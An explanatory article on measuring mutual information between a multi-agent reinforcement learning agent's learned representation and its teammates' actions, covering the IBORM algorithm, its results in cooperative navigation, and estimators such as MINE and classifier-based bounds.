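# Mutual information between an agent's learned representation and other agents' actions as a measure of mutual understanding

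## Agents that learn together, their representations and mutual information

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. A typical example is a group of robots that divide the work of a warehouse. In cooperative problems, all the agents work for one reward, and the team usually improves over thousands of attempts. This raises the questions of whether the teammates have learned to anticipate one another and whether an observer can detect this inside their neural networks. Improvement alone does not show that they have, because a team can also improve without anticipation, for example by learning a fixed division of the work.

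Jin, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Advise and Learning from Advice in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, estimated the mutual information I(Z_i; A_j) between agent i's representation, Z_i, and the action of a teammate j, A_j. Z_i consists of intermediate numbers that agent i's network computes as it processes its observations, and I(Z_i; A_j) is how much knowing Z_i reduces uncertainty about A_j, on average. The estimate rose during training, broadly in step with reward, and they interpreted the rise as growing "mutual understanding". Such measurements are still uncommon. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, described interpretability as "anecdotal" in the multi-agent field.

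### Cooperative navigation

Jin and colleagues used a standard test task called cooperative navigation. In its smallest common form, three agents and three targets start at random positions on a plane, and the agents must spread out so that each target has an agent on it.

The *state* is the full description of the environment at one moment: where every agent and target is, and how fast each agent is moving. An *observation* is what a single agent receives. In Farama's *Simple Spread*, a maintained public version of the task, an agent observes its own position and velocity and the relative positions of the targets and the other agents. An *action* is what the agent does next, and the available actions differ between versions of the task. Simple Spread has five (stay, left, right, down, up). In the version Jin and colleagues used, an action is the choice of a target, and the agent moves one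 metre towards it before choosing again.

A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The *reward* is a number each agent receives after every step. In Simple Spread, the reward is higher the closer each target is to its nearest agent, and an agent loses a point for each collision. An *episode* is one attempt that starts from a new random placement and lasts 25 steps by default. The *return* is the total reward over an episode. Training adjusts the policies to raise the average return.

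As Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the problem, all agents choose their actions in parallel at each step, each from its own local information. Agent i therefore commits itself before it can know what agent j is about to do. This also makes learning harder. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, pointed out that the environment seems to shift under each agent, because its teammates' policies change as they learn. The same action in the same state can lead to one result early in training and another result later. The trouble disappears once all the actions are known:

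P(s′ | s, a_1, …, a_N, π_1, …, π_N) = P(s′ | s, a_1, …, a_N)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the next state, and a and π are the actions and policies of the N agents. Given the current state and the actions, the next state doesn't depend on the policies. A single agent therefore lacks only its teammates' actions to predict the next state, which helps explain why it is natural to look for a teammate's action A_j in the agent's representation Z_i.

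In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) note that researchers most often train representations of other agents to predict their next actions, and they object to using this target for every task. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent's next action is all there is to know, but a chess player who could foresee only the next move would still be missing most of what matters. Cooperative navigation is more like rock-paper-scissors when the action is a choice of target, and more like chess when it is a small movement.

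### Why the return does not answer the question

Lowe and colleagues wrote that their agents in cooperative navigation "learn to infer the landmark they must cover". According to the Farama documentation, agents that observe only their nearest neighbours can generally solve the same task with locally greedy policies, roughly by heading for whatever nearby target looks free. A good return therefore doesn't show whether agents have learned to infer their landmarks or are following a greedy policy.

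Teams that earn nearly the same return can differ in how well they coordinate. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) trained teams with a range of algorithms in a simulated task-allocation problem and compared the algorithms in pairs. In 121 of 276 comparisons, the average returns were within 1% of each other. In 31 of those 121, one team's agents picked the same task as a teammate at least twice as often as the other's. These clashes did little harm in this environment, since the nearest agent kept the task and the others only lost a step, so the result may overstate how much return hides differences in coordination in tasks where clashes do more harm. Still, when Cardei and colleagues added a penalty for clashes during training, one algorithm's clash rate fell by 22.4% while its return on the task itself changed by less than 0.4%.

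*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that rewards agents for predicting one another. At each step, each of four agents chooses an action and guesses the others' actions, and the shared reward is the accuracy of the guesses. Agents with memory scored 9.97. "Blind" agents, trained without any observations, even of their own past actions, scored 8.94 with memory and 9.23 without. The blind teams had settled on conventions, fixed patterns of behaviour that made every agent easy to guess. When the experimenters replaced two of the four teammates with programs that followed their own fixed rules, every kind of agent, including those with observations, dropped to between 4 and 5. Agents with memory did learn to track such rule-following partners from observation when they trained alongside them from the start, so the networks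 were capable of this, but the original game had not required it.

So a team can do well even at a game where members predict one another, without any of them learning about the others. To detect such learning, we need a measure that separates what an agent learns about a teammate from what anyone could have guessed beforehand.

### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory supplies such a quantity. Its starting point is *entropy*, the average uncertainty about a variable. For an action A with possible values a,

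H(A) = Σ_a p(a) log₂ (1 / p(a))

Entropy and mutual information are measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. *A visual introduction to information theory* (Pinkard and Waller, 2022) explains a bit as the information gained by ruling out half of the probability. A choice between two equally likely targets has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice that always has the same outcome has an entropy of 0. Natural logarithms give nats instead, and 1 bit is about 0.693 nats.

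*Conditional entropy* is the uncertainty about A that remains, on average, for someone who knows the representation Z:

H(A | Z) = Σ_z p(z) Σ_a p(a | z) log₂ (1 / p(a | z))

*Mutual information* is the difference between the two:

I(Z; A) = H(A) − H(A | Z) = Σ_z Σ_a p(z, a) log₂ ( p(z, a) / (p(z) p(a)) )

The mutual information between Z and A is zero exactly when they are independent. Unlike a correlation coefficient, it captures any statistical dependence, linear or not, which matters because neural networks may encode information nonlinearly.

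Take two agents and two targets, left and right, and suppose that agent 1's whole representation is a single unit that is either 0 or 1. Over many episodes an observer records the unit together with the target that agent 2 chooses, and obtains these joint probabilities:

| | Agent 2 goes left | Agent 2 goes right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z = 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Z = 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

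Before looking at the unit, the observer faces two equally likely targets, so H(A) = 1 bit. If the unit is 0, agent 2 goes left with probability 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, and the remaining uncertainty is

0.8 × log₂(1 / 0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(1 / 0.2) = 0.258 + 0.464 = 0.722 bits

By symmetry, the entropy of A is also 0.722 bits when Z = 1, so I(Z; A) = 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits, or 0.193 nats. Someone can predict agent 2's target from the unit alone with 80% accuracy, even though the unit carries little more than a quarter of the 1 bit needed to determine the target.

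Accuracy can be high even when mutual information is zero. Suppose that agent 2 goes left in 90% of episodes, regardless of the unit's value. A bettor who always says "left" is right 90% of the time, but the mutual information is zero because knowing the unit's value doesn't help predict the action. Mutual information also doesn't depend on which value stands for which action. If agent 1's network used 1 for left and 0 for right, the result in the first example would still be 0.278 bits.

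The representations that agents learn in practice are long lists of real numbers, with too many possible values to fit in a table. Pinkard and Waller show that the definition of mutual information still applies, with integrals in place of sums, and that mutual information keeps its meaning even though entropy is harder to interpret for continuous quantities. In practice, researchers have to estimate mutual information from samples.

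### Two limits

For a discrete action A, the mutual information I(Z; A) cannot exceed the entropy H(A), because conditional entropy cannot be negative. This ceiling is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, for three equally likely targets, and about 2.32 bits for the five movements of Simple Spread if they are equally likely. A value is therefore hard to interpret without its ceiling. *Variational Autoencoders for Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) reports estimates of the mutual information between an agent's representation and its opponent's identity that range from 0.70 to 1.41 nats. The highest estimate is for an earlier method by Grover and colleagues, at the 25th time step of a predator-prey game. The opponents were equally likely, so the ceiling was the entropy of a uniform choice among them, 1.61 nats, and the highest estimate was fairly close to it.

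The maximum possible mutual information also depends on the teammate's behaviour. If a teammate always takes the same action, its action entropy is zero, so the mutual information is also zero, however well the others predict it. The blind teams without memory must have come close to this, since a network that receives the same empty input at every step can vary its behaviour only at random, and random behaviour would have made the guesses less accurate.

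A further limit concerns the route by which information reaches the representation. Agent i's network computes Z_i from its observation O_i, so once O_i is known, Z_i has nothing to add about A_j. The *data processing inequality* then states that

I(Z_i; A_j) ≤ I(O_i; A_j)

Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives a short proof. It needs *conditional mutual information*, the information that two variables still share once a third is known: I(A; O | Z) = H(A | Z) − H(A | O, Z). With the subscripts dropped, the information that O and Z jointly hold about A splits up in two ways:

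I(A; O, Z) = I(A; Z) + I(A; O | Z)

I(A; O, Z) = I(A; O) + I(A; Z | O)

The last term, I(A; Z | O), is zero because Z adds no information about A once O is known. Since I(A; O | Z) cannot be negative, I(A; Z) is at most I(A; O). The argument holds whether the processing is deterministic or involves chance. For a network with memory, O_i must stand for everything the agent has received since the episode began, and the network's weights must stay fixed during the measurement.

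Training can thus teach an encoder, the part of the network that turns observations into the representation, to keep the information an observation contains about a teammate, but not to add to it.

### What "mutual understanding" could mean

The phrase covers at least three different claims about a pair of agents.

On the weakest reading of mutual understanding, each agent's representation carries information about what the other does. I(Z_i; A_j) measures this information directly. This is a modest claim, because a raw observation, such as a list of coordinates, involves no understanding, yet by the data processing inequality it always carries at least as much information about the teammate as any layer computed from it.

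Saying that each agent uses the information is a stronger claim than saying its representation contains it, because use means that the agent's behaviour would change if the information did. For example, an agent in cooperative navigation might always head for the leftmost target. Its inputs include its teammates' positions, and its hidden layers may well retain enough about them to predict where the teammates are going. I(Z_i; A_j) should be high if agents use information about each other's actions, but it could also be high for this agent, which would go left whatever its teammates did.

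The most demanding claim is that each agent also represents that the other is modelling it. This is closest to what people ordinarily mean by understanding each other, and to what psychologists call theory of mind. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) defines theory of mind as the ability to reason about the mental states of oneself and others, including intentions, beliefs and preferences. If two agents are equally far from the same target, agent 1 might give way because it has registered that agent 2 is speeding up, much as it would avoid a rolling ball, or because its network represents agent 2 as expecting it to give way. Agent 2's action A_2 can be identical in both cases, so information about A_2 does not distinguish them. Distinguishing them would require testing whether agent 1's representation contains information about agent 2's prediction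 of agent 1, beyond information about what agent 2 does.

Mutual understanding requires each agent to have information about the other, which a single mutual information value cannot establish. Mutual information is symmetric in its two variables, so I(Z_1; A_2) equals I(A_2; Z_1), but both measure only the information agent 1's representation contains about agent 2's action. Whether agent 2 has information about agent 1 must be measured separately with I(Z_2; A_1), and the two values can differ widely. For example, if each agent in Simple Spread observes only its nearest neighbour, agent 1's nearest neighbour may be agent 2 while agent 2's is agent 3. Three agents make six such ordered pairs. In the experiment of Jin and colleagues, all agents shared one policy and started from random positions, so the two directions should agree on average because the agents are interchangeable. They may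 not agree in teams whose members have different networks, roles or fields of view. In such teams, a single average over all pairs could conceal an agent that follows its teammates closely while their representations contain almost no information about it.

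## How an agent's representation of other agents is trained

Jin, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Information-Bottleneck-Based Behavior Representation Learning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, designed the encoder they measured in 2022. Their algorithm, IBORM, trains an agent to choose its own target and, at the same time, infer which target each teammate has chosen. This training puts information about teammates' actions into the representation by design, which matters when interpreting the measurement.

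### From positions to a choice of target

IBORM is a form of deep Q-learning. A neural network outputs a *Q-value* for each available action, an estimate of the total future reward if the agent takes that action now. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. In cooperative navigation with seven targets, the network outputs seven Q-values.

An agent's correct Q-value depends on what its teammates do at the same step, which the agent does not observe. *Stabilizing Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning by Implicitly Estimating Other Agents' Behaviors* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by giving the Q-network each teammate's positions at two adjacent steps, since a change of position partly reveals the action behind it. The paper's algorithm, SMADQN, has no labels for teammates' actions, so its network learns to infer those actions only if doing so improves the Q-values.

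IBORM uses the same positions but processes them in separate stages:

1. For each teammate j, an encoder receives the positions of the targets and the last and current positions of j.
2. The encoder's two layers, of 32 and 16 units, turn these into a representation z_j, a list of 16 numbers.
3. A classifier with layers of 16 and 32 units turns z_j into a probability for each target that j chose it.
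4. A decision network with layers of 300 and 200 units receives the agent's own observation and one z per teammate, and outputs the Q-values.

The decision network receives z_j, not the classifier's probabilities, so the classifier affects the agent's choices only by shaping z_j during training. The agent uses the same encoder for every teammate, which keeps the encoder small, whereas a network that outputs every teammate's action at once grows quickly with the team, as *Scalable Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Collective Influence Estimation* (2026) points out. The decision network's input still grows with the team, from 32 numbers about teammates in a team of three to 96 in a team of seven.

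The encoder is not especially narrow, despite the word "bottleneck" in the title. If each position is a pair of coordinates, it receives 10 numbers per teammate when there are three targets and 18 when there are seven, and it outputs 16 in both cases. Any real compression has to come from the loss, which training minimises.

### The four terms of the loss

For one teammate j, with O_j for what the agent observes about j, the loss is

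L = CE + 10 · RL + 0.001 · I(O_j; Z_j) − 0.1 · I(Z_j; A_j)

Jin and colleagues found the three weights by trying combinations of values in a grid search. The terms have different scales, so the weights alone do not show how strongly each term affects training.

CE is the *cross-entropy* between the classifier's output and the teammate's true action. If the classifier gives the true action a probability q, the cross-entropy for that example is ln(1/q), which is 0.22 nats for q = 0.8 and 2.30 nats for q = 0.1. Training reduces this value, which pushes the classifier to give the true action a high probability and the encoder to produce representations that help the classifier do so.

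RL, the reinforcement learning loss, is the squared difference between the Q-value of the action the agent took and a better-informed estimate, which is the reward the agent then received plus the highest Q-value at the next step. This loss also trains the encoder, so z_j can retain information that helps with navigation but is unrelated to which target j chose.

The I(O_j; Z_j) term penalizes information that the representation retains about the observation, and the I(Z_j; A_j) term, which has a minus sign, rewards information about the teammate's action. Jin and colleagues estimate both with MINE, a network trained to estimate mutual information from samples, and alternate between updating the estimators and updating the agent.

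The quantity that Jin and colleagues tracked in 2022 as a sign of mutual understanding is thus also part of the loss. It would be there indirectly even without the bonus. Cross-entropy is never smaller than the conditional entropy H(A | Z), and exceeds it by the average mismatch between the classifier's probabilities and the true ones. It follows that

I(Z; A) = H(A) − H(A | Z) ≥ H(A) − CE

With three equally likely targets, H(A) is 1.10 nats. If the cross-entropy falls to 0.30 nats, the mutual information must be at least 0.80 nats. Minimising the cross-entropy should raise I(Z; A) during training whether or not the agents coordinate better, which complicates any comparison with reward. *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018) looked for information about teammates' final landmarks in the hidden layers of networks trained only to do the task, without this loss.

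The usual argument for adding labels is that reward alone may be too weak a training signal. *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) trains an agent's hidden state to predict its teammates' future motion and rewards, because information about teammates may not directly affect the agent's own reward, so reinforcement learning could overlook it. Such training complicates measurement, because the encoder will retain information about teammates even where the agent's decisions do not depend on it.

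### The information bottleneck

The penalty and the bonus together form an *information bottleneck*, a general method for compressing data. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, asked how to shorten a signal while keeping what is relevant in it. What is relevant depends on the purpose: someone who wants the words of a speech recording can do with a transcript, but someone who wants to identify the speaker can't. They therefore defined relevance by a second variable, Y, and looked for the code Z of a signal X that minimises

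I(X; Z) − κ I(Z; Y)

In IBORM, X is the observation of a teammate and Y is the teammate's action. The number κ (Tishby and colleagues write β) sets how much detail about X is worth keeping for each bit of information about Y. At κ = 0, the best code maps every observation to a single point. As κ approaches infinity, the code can become arbitrarily detailed.

Suppose an agent's observation of its teammate, X, takes one of eight equally likely forms, four of which occur when the teammate goes left and four when it goes right. A code that copies the observation has 3 bits of information about X and 1 bit about the teammate's action, Y, for a total of 3 − κ. A code with one value for left and one for right has 1 bit about each, for a total of 1 − κ. An empty code has a total of 0. Lower totals are better, so the two-valued code is always better than the copy, and it is better than the empty code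 when κ is greater than 1.

IBORM's weights correspond to κ = 0.1 / 0.001 = 100. The objective penalizes losing 1 bit about the action as much as carrying 100 extra bits about the observation, so the pressure to compress is mild.

It is also unclear what the penalty measures. Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved that when the input is continuous and the network adds no noise, I(X; Z) is infinite for almost every setting of the weights. The proof covers several common types of unit, including tanh, sigmoid and leaky ReLU, but not the plain ReLU. For discrete inputs, according to *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), I(X; Z) in tanh and similar networks is a constant that does not depend on the weights. Positions are continuous, and IBORM's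 encoder, as Jin and colleagues describe it, has no source of noise. If it uses one of the covered types of unit, the true penalty is infinite, and MINE's finite estimate reflects the estimator's limits. The bonus does not have this problem, because I(Z; A) cannot exceed H(A).

Amjad and Geiger attribute the successes of bottleneck training to departures from the strict bottleneck principle, such as adding noise or using a better-behaved objective. Something similar may be true of IBORM, where penalizing an imperfect estimate affected learning.

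### Recognition and forecast

According to the time indices in the algorithm, the classifier learns to identify the action a teammate took at step t. The target an agent chooses at step t determines its position at step t + 1. IBORM then stores each teammate's positions at t and t + 1 together with the action the teammate took at t.

| | Teammate positions given to the encoder | Teammate's action at step t |
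|---|---|---|
| Training on a stored example | at t and t + 1 | already visible in the move |
| Choosing an action at step t | at t − 1 and t | not yet visible |

The label is the action that produced the move the encoder has just received. Training therefore teaches the encoder to recognize a choice the teammate has already made, rather than to predict the next one.

Recognizing a teammate's target here is largely a matter of geometry. Suppose a teammate moves from (0, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), with one target at (3, 4) and another at (4, −3). The move points at (3, 4), so the teammate chose that target. An observer can work this out from the positions alone, without knowing how the teammate makes its decisions. The target is hard to identify only when two targets lie in nearly the same direction.

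The 2022 version of the loss has the same time indices in its mutual information terms. In one place it gives the classifier the positions at t − 1 and t, which would turn the task into a forecast. This is probably a misprint, because it disagrees with the rest of the formula and with the 2021 algorithm. Jin and colleagues define the quantity they plotted as MI(z; a), with no time indices. If they paired z with actions as the loss does, their curves show how well the encoder learned to recognise moves.

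An agent choosing its target at step t needs to predict its teammates' choices at that step. Recognition of their last choices can provide this prediction if teammates tend to repeat them. When Jin and colleagues introduced SMADQN in 2020, they used the estimate of the last action in place of the current one because, they argued, the optimal policy "has continuity property". The assumption is reasonable for cooperative navigation. The area measures 15 by 15 metres, so an agent often needs several steps to reach a target, and it makes the same choice at each step if it keeps that target.

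How much a recognised choice is worth as a forecast depends on how often teammates stick to their choices. Take three equally likely targets and an encoder that identifies the last choice perfectly but retains nothing else. Its information about the last choice is the full 1.58 bits. If the teammate keeps its target with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches to either of the others with equal probability, the uncertainty about the next choice is

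0.9 × log₂(1 / 0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1 / 0.05) = 0.57 bits

and the encoder has 1.02 bits about the next choice. If the teammate keeps its target only half the time, this falls to 0.08 bits, although recognition is still perfect.

The substitution fails when an agent switches targets, which is likely to matter most when two agents are heading for the same target and one has to give way. IBORM's z can contain more than the last choice, because the encoder also receives the positions of the teammate and the targets, which could help predict a switch. Only the reinforcement learning term trains the encoder to keep this extra information.

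That term has a timing mismatch of its own. When training updates the Q-value of an agent's action at step t, the decision network receives representations of the moves from t to t + 1, which reflect what the teammates chose at the same moment. During play, it receives representations of the previous moves. The network thus learns partly from information it won't have when it acts, and its inputs in training and play match only to the extent that teammates' choices stay the same from one step to the next.

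The 2022 training method may have made the agents more persistent. It adds an advisor, a network that observes all agents' decisions and proposes better ones. Part of the advisor's loss penalises differences between an agent's decisions at adjacent steps. Agents that learn from this advice should change targets less often, which would make an agent's current choice, once recognised, a better predictor of its next one.

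### Comparison with SMADQN and SMADRON

To find out whether the extra terms helped, Jin and colleagues compared IBORM with two simpler algorithms in 2021. SMADQN has only the reinforcement learning loss. SMADRON, which they built for the comparison, adds the cross-entropy on teammates' actions but leaves out the two information terms. They trained each algorithm for 10,000 episodes and tested the resulting policy on 1,000 random placements. In a successful episode, the agents reach different targets. The success rates were:

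| Number of agents | SMADQN | SMADRON | IBORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98.2% | 98.9% | 99.3% |
| 4 | 97.8% | 96.9% | 98.1% |
| 5 | 96.1% | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| 6 | 91.2% | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| 7 | 0.0% | 82.5% | 87.8% |

Action labels made the clearest difference with seven agents, where SMADQN failed completely and SMADRON succeeded in 82.5% of episodes. But with four or five agents, SMADRON did worse than SMADQN. SMADQN also lacks a separate encoder, so the labels may not fully explain the result with seven agents.

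SMADRON and IBORM have the same network structure, so comparing them is a cleaner test of the information terms. IBORM's success rate was 5.3 percentage points higher with seven agents and 4.2 points higher with five, and the two tied with six. With 1,000 test episodes, the difference at seven agents has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so chance in the test placements is unlikely to explain it. The gap of 0.4 points at three agents is about the size of its standard error. Chance in training is harder to rule out, because the 2021 paper gives a single success rate for each algorithm and team size, with no spread across repeated runs. IBORM's result with seven agents does seem stable, because Jin and colleagues trained it again in 2022 from three random seeds, for 20,000 episodes each, and its success rate averaged 87.4%. With ten agents, its success rate was only 1.5%.

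Jin and colleagues also varied the weights of the two information terms with six agents. Performance fell when either weight was set to zero. A large penalty on I(O; Z) could make learning fail, which they put down to the encoder discarding too much. The bonus for I(Z; A) worked best at intermediate weights. When its weight was too small, learning slowed, and they suggest that the representation then held too little about teammates to help much. When its weight was too large, learning also slowed and the agents earned less reward. They attribute this to the large bonus weakening the reinforcement learning term by comparison, which leaves z with too little information about the task.

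So more information about teammates' actions does not always help the team, even in the algorithm designed around that information. *TransAM* (2025), which compares several methods for modelling other agents, reports a similar trade-off. Two methods trained to imitate other agents' behaviour, PEL and CAIL, reconstructed their actions more accurately than a third, LIAM, but earned much lower returns. But the trade-off is not inevitable, since the paper's own method combined accurate reconstruction with high returns in strictly cooperative tasks.

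### Other ways to represent teammates

IBORM's label is unusual because it refers to an action that the input already reveals. The method that inspired SMADRON used a label that had to be forecast. In *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016) gave an agent a separate *opponent network*, whose inputs in a simulated soccer game included the opponent's latest move and how often it had made each kind of move. They trained this network either through the Q-values alone or with an added label, such as the opponent's action in the current state. The label raised the average reward from 0.660 to 0.672 in one architecture and lowered it from 0.675 to 0.664 in another, which combined several expert networks. With or without the label, both architectures did better than a standard Q-network without an opponent network, which averaged 0.616, so in that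 game adding the opponent network mattered more than adding the label.

Other networks predict the beliefs, intentions or policies behind agents' actions. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained an observer on many different agents moving about in grid worlds. One part of the observer summarises an agent's past episodes, another summarises the current episode up to the previous step, and a third uses both summaries and the current state to predict the next action. With suitable labels, the observer also learned to predict agents' beliefs, including false ones. But it only watched agents that acted alone, so its predictions were not used for coordination. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, a network estimates a cooking partner's current intentions, such as picking up an onion, and the agent uses these estimates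 to select a policy suited to that kind of partner. *Dreaming Of Others* (2026) represents the teammate in a separate part of a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will develop, and trains that part to predict the teammate's policy.

The information bottleneck is also used in *coordination graphs*, which specify which agents exchange information at each step. *Heterogeneous Information-Bottleneck Coordination Graphs for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Duan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) compresses both the links between agents and the messages they carry. It adds random noise to the representations so that the compression penalty stays finite and can be computed with a formula instead of an estimator such as MINE. On a StarCraft combat map with three types of unit, the method won 81.4% of games when links within a group had more capacity than links between groups, compared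 with 54.2% when all links had the same capacity.

Duan and colleagues have no separate bonus for relevant information, because they argue that the reinforcement learning loss already provides one. Let Y be the best joint action of the team, K the number of possible joint actions, Δ the smallest difference in value between the best joint action and any other, and ℓ the reinforcement learning loss. Under assumptions that include a converged target network, they prove that

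I(Y; Z) ≥ H(Y) − h(ε) − ε log(K − 1), where ε = 4Kℓ / Δ²

and h(ε) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability ε. As the loss approaches zero, the representation must contain everything about the best joint action. The guarantee weakens quickly as teams grow, however. With Δ = 1, it has no force until the loss falls below about 0.009 for three agents with three actions each, and below about 0.0000003 for seven agents with seven actions each. It also concerns a different quantity from the one Jin and colleagues measured. Y is what the team ought to do, and when teammates act otherwise, information about Y need not reveal what they actually do.

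## Estimating the mutual information from samples

The 16 numbers in Z, IBORM's representation of a teammate, almost never take exactly the same values twice in a recording, so counting cases, as in the two-target table, fails. Each observed value of Z appears with only one action, so the action looks perfectly predictable from Z, and the estimate equals the full entropy H(A) even if Z has nothing to do with the teammate.

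Sorting each of the 16 numbers into ten bins doesn't help either, because it creates 10¹⁶ cells, almost all of them empty. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) notes that the number of samples such methods need grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and that many of these methods fail beyond about ten dimensions. Researchers therefore usually fit a model to the samples and compute the estimate from the model.

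### MINE and the Donsker–Varadhan bound

*Mutual Information Neural Estimation* (Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues, 2018) introduced MINE, which trains a network to distinguish *true pairs* from *shuffled pairs*. A true pair contains a representation z and the action a that the teammate took at that moment. A shuffled pair contains z and an action from some other moment, which breaks any link between the two.

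Let p be the distribution of true pairs and s the distribution of shuffled pairs, so that s(z, a) = p(z) p(a). Writing E_p for an average over true pairs and E_s for an average over shuffled ones, the definition of mutual information becomes

I(Z; A) = E_p[ln(p / s)]

This is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of p from s, a measure of how much two distributions differ that is never negative. Nobody knows p or s in practice, but there is a lower bound that needs only samples from them. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, give a short proof. For any third distribution r,

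E_p[ln(p / s)] = E_p[ln(r / s)] + E_p[ln(p / r)]

The last term is also a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so dropping it can only make the right-hand side smaller. Now let a network give every pair a score T(z, a), and build r by weighting each shuffled pair by e^T and rescaling: r = s e^T / E_s[e^T]. Substituting this r gives the Donsker–Varadhan bound:

I(Z; A) ≥ E_p[T] − ln E_s[e^T]

The bound holds for every choice of scores and is exact when T equals ln(p / s) plus any constant. Training the network to raise the right-hand side therefore brings the bound closer to the true value.

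In the two-target table, the unit and the action match when the unit is 0 and agent 2 goes left, or when the unit is 1 and agent 2 goes right. They match in 80% of true pairs and 50% of shuffled ones. A crude network that scores matches 1 and mismatches 0 gives a bound of 0.8 − ln(0.5e + 0.5) = 0.18 nats. The best scores, ln(0.4 / 0.25) = 0.47 for a match and ln(0.1 / 0.25) = −0.92 for a mismatch, give the exact value of 0.193 nats.

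To measure an agent's representation with MINE:

1. Freeze the agents' networks and record representations and teammates' actions during play.
2. Draw a batch of true pairs from the recording.
3. Permute the actions within the batch to make shuffled pairs.
4. Score all the pairs, and subtract the logarithm of the average e^T over the shuffled pairs from the average T over the true pairs.
5. Adjust the scoring network to raise the result, then return to step 2.
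6. Stop when the result no longer improves on pairs kept out of training.

Finite batches bias both the gradient and the estimate. The gradient in step 5 divides by the batch average of e^T, and a ratio of batch averages does not, on average, equal the ratio of the true averages. Belghazi and colleagues reduce this bias by using a moving average over recent batches. The estimate tends to be too high because MINE subtracts the logarithm of a batch average, which tends to be too low. A MINE estimate from a finite sample is therefore not guaranteed to be a lower bound on the mutual information, although the same formula with true averages is.

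Variance is a more serious problem. Rare shuffled pairs with very high scores can dominate the average of e^T, and a batch may contain none of them. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, proved that even with perfect scores, the variance of the logarithmic term is at least (e^I − 1) / n for large n, where n is the number of shuffled pairs. A standard deviation of 0.1 nats requires at least 600 shuffled pairs when the true value is ln 7, or 1.95 nats, and at least about 2.2 million when it is 10 nats. Song and Ermon's estimator, SMILE, limits the scores in the logarithmic term to a fixed range, which lowers the variance but can add bias.

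MINE can also overfit. A flexible network can memorise the true pairs in the recording and give them high scores, which pushes the estimate above the true value. Abdelaleem and colleagues observed this kind of overfitting in two related estimators, on data whose true mutual information they knew. The estimate on the training data rose past the true value with no visible change as it did so, while the estimate on held-out data rose, peaked and then collapsed. They recommend stopping at the held-out peak and reporting the training estimate at that point.

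### A simpler bound for discrete actions

When the action is one of a few choices, an ordinary classifier can replace the scoring network. The inequality I(Z; A) ≥ H(A) − CE, used earlier to show that IBORM's cross-entropy loss pushes up the mutual information, also provides a way to measure it. The cross-entropy must be computed on episodes held out from training, because a classifier that has memorised its training data can have a cross-entropy near zero on it.

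With seven equally likely targets, H(A) = ln 7 = 1.95 nats. If the held-out cross-entropy is 0.60 nats, then

I(Z; A) ≥ 1.95 − 0.60 = 1.35 nats

The representation thus has at least 69% of the information needed to determine the target. The true mutual information may be anywhere from 1.35 to 1.95 nats, because the classifier may have missed some information. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) recommends using the best-performing classifier because it gives the tightest bound. Usable information is a separate quantity that measures how much a deliberately limited classifier can extract. H(A) must be the entropy of the teammate's actual choices. If the teammate favours some targets and H(A) is only 1.70 nats, the same cross-entropy gives a lower bound of only 1.10 nats.

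This bound is a special case of the Donsker–Varadhan bound in which the score is T = ln(c(a | z) / p(a)), where c(a | z) is the classifier's probability for action a given z. The average of e^T over shuffled pairs is then exactly 1, because the classifier's probabilities sum to 1 for every z. The logarithm of this average, the term responsible for MINE's high variance, is therefore zero.

It is also easy to attach a margin of error. McAllester and Stratos point out that if the loss on a single example cannot exceed F, the true cross-entropy lies within

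F √( ln(2 / δ) / (2N) )

of the average over N independent held-out examples, with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose the classifier never gives any target a probability below 1%, so that F = ln 100 = 4.61. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.06 nats, and the guaranteed information falls only from 1.35 to 1.28 nats. The examples must be independent, though, and successive steps of one episode are not. Taking one step from each episode would satisfy this condition.

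For IBORM, the cross-entropy of its own classifier on fresh episodes would give a lower bound without training anything new.

### Contrastive and nearest-neighbour estimators

*Contrastive estimators*, of which InfoNCE is the best known, have a network pick which of the K actions in a batch belongs to a given representation. The estimate is ln K minus the cross-entropy of this choice, as *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021) shows. Since cross-entropy cannot be negative, the estimate cannot exceed ln K, which is 4.85 nats for a batch of 128.

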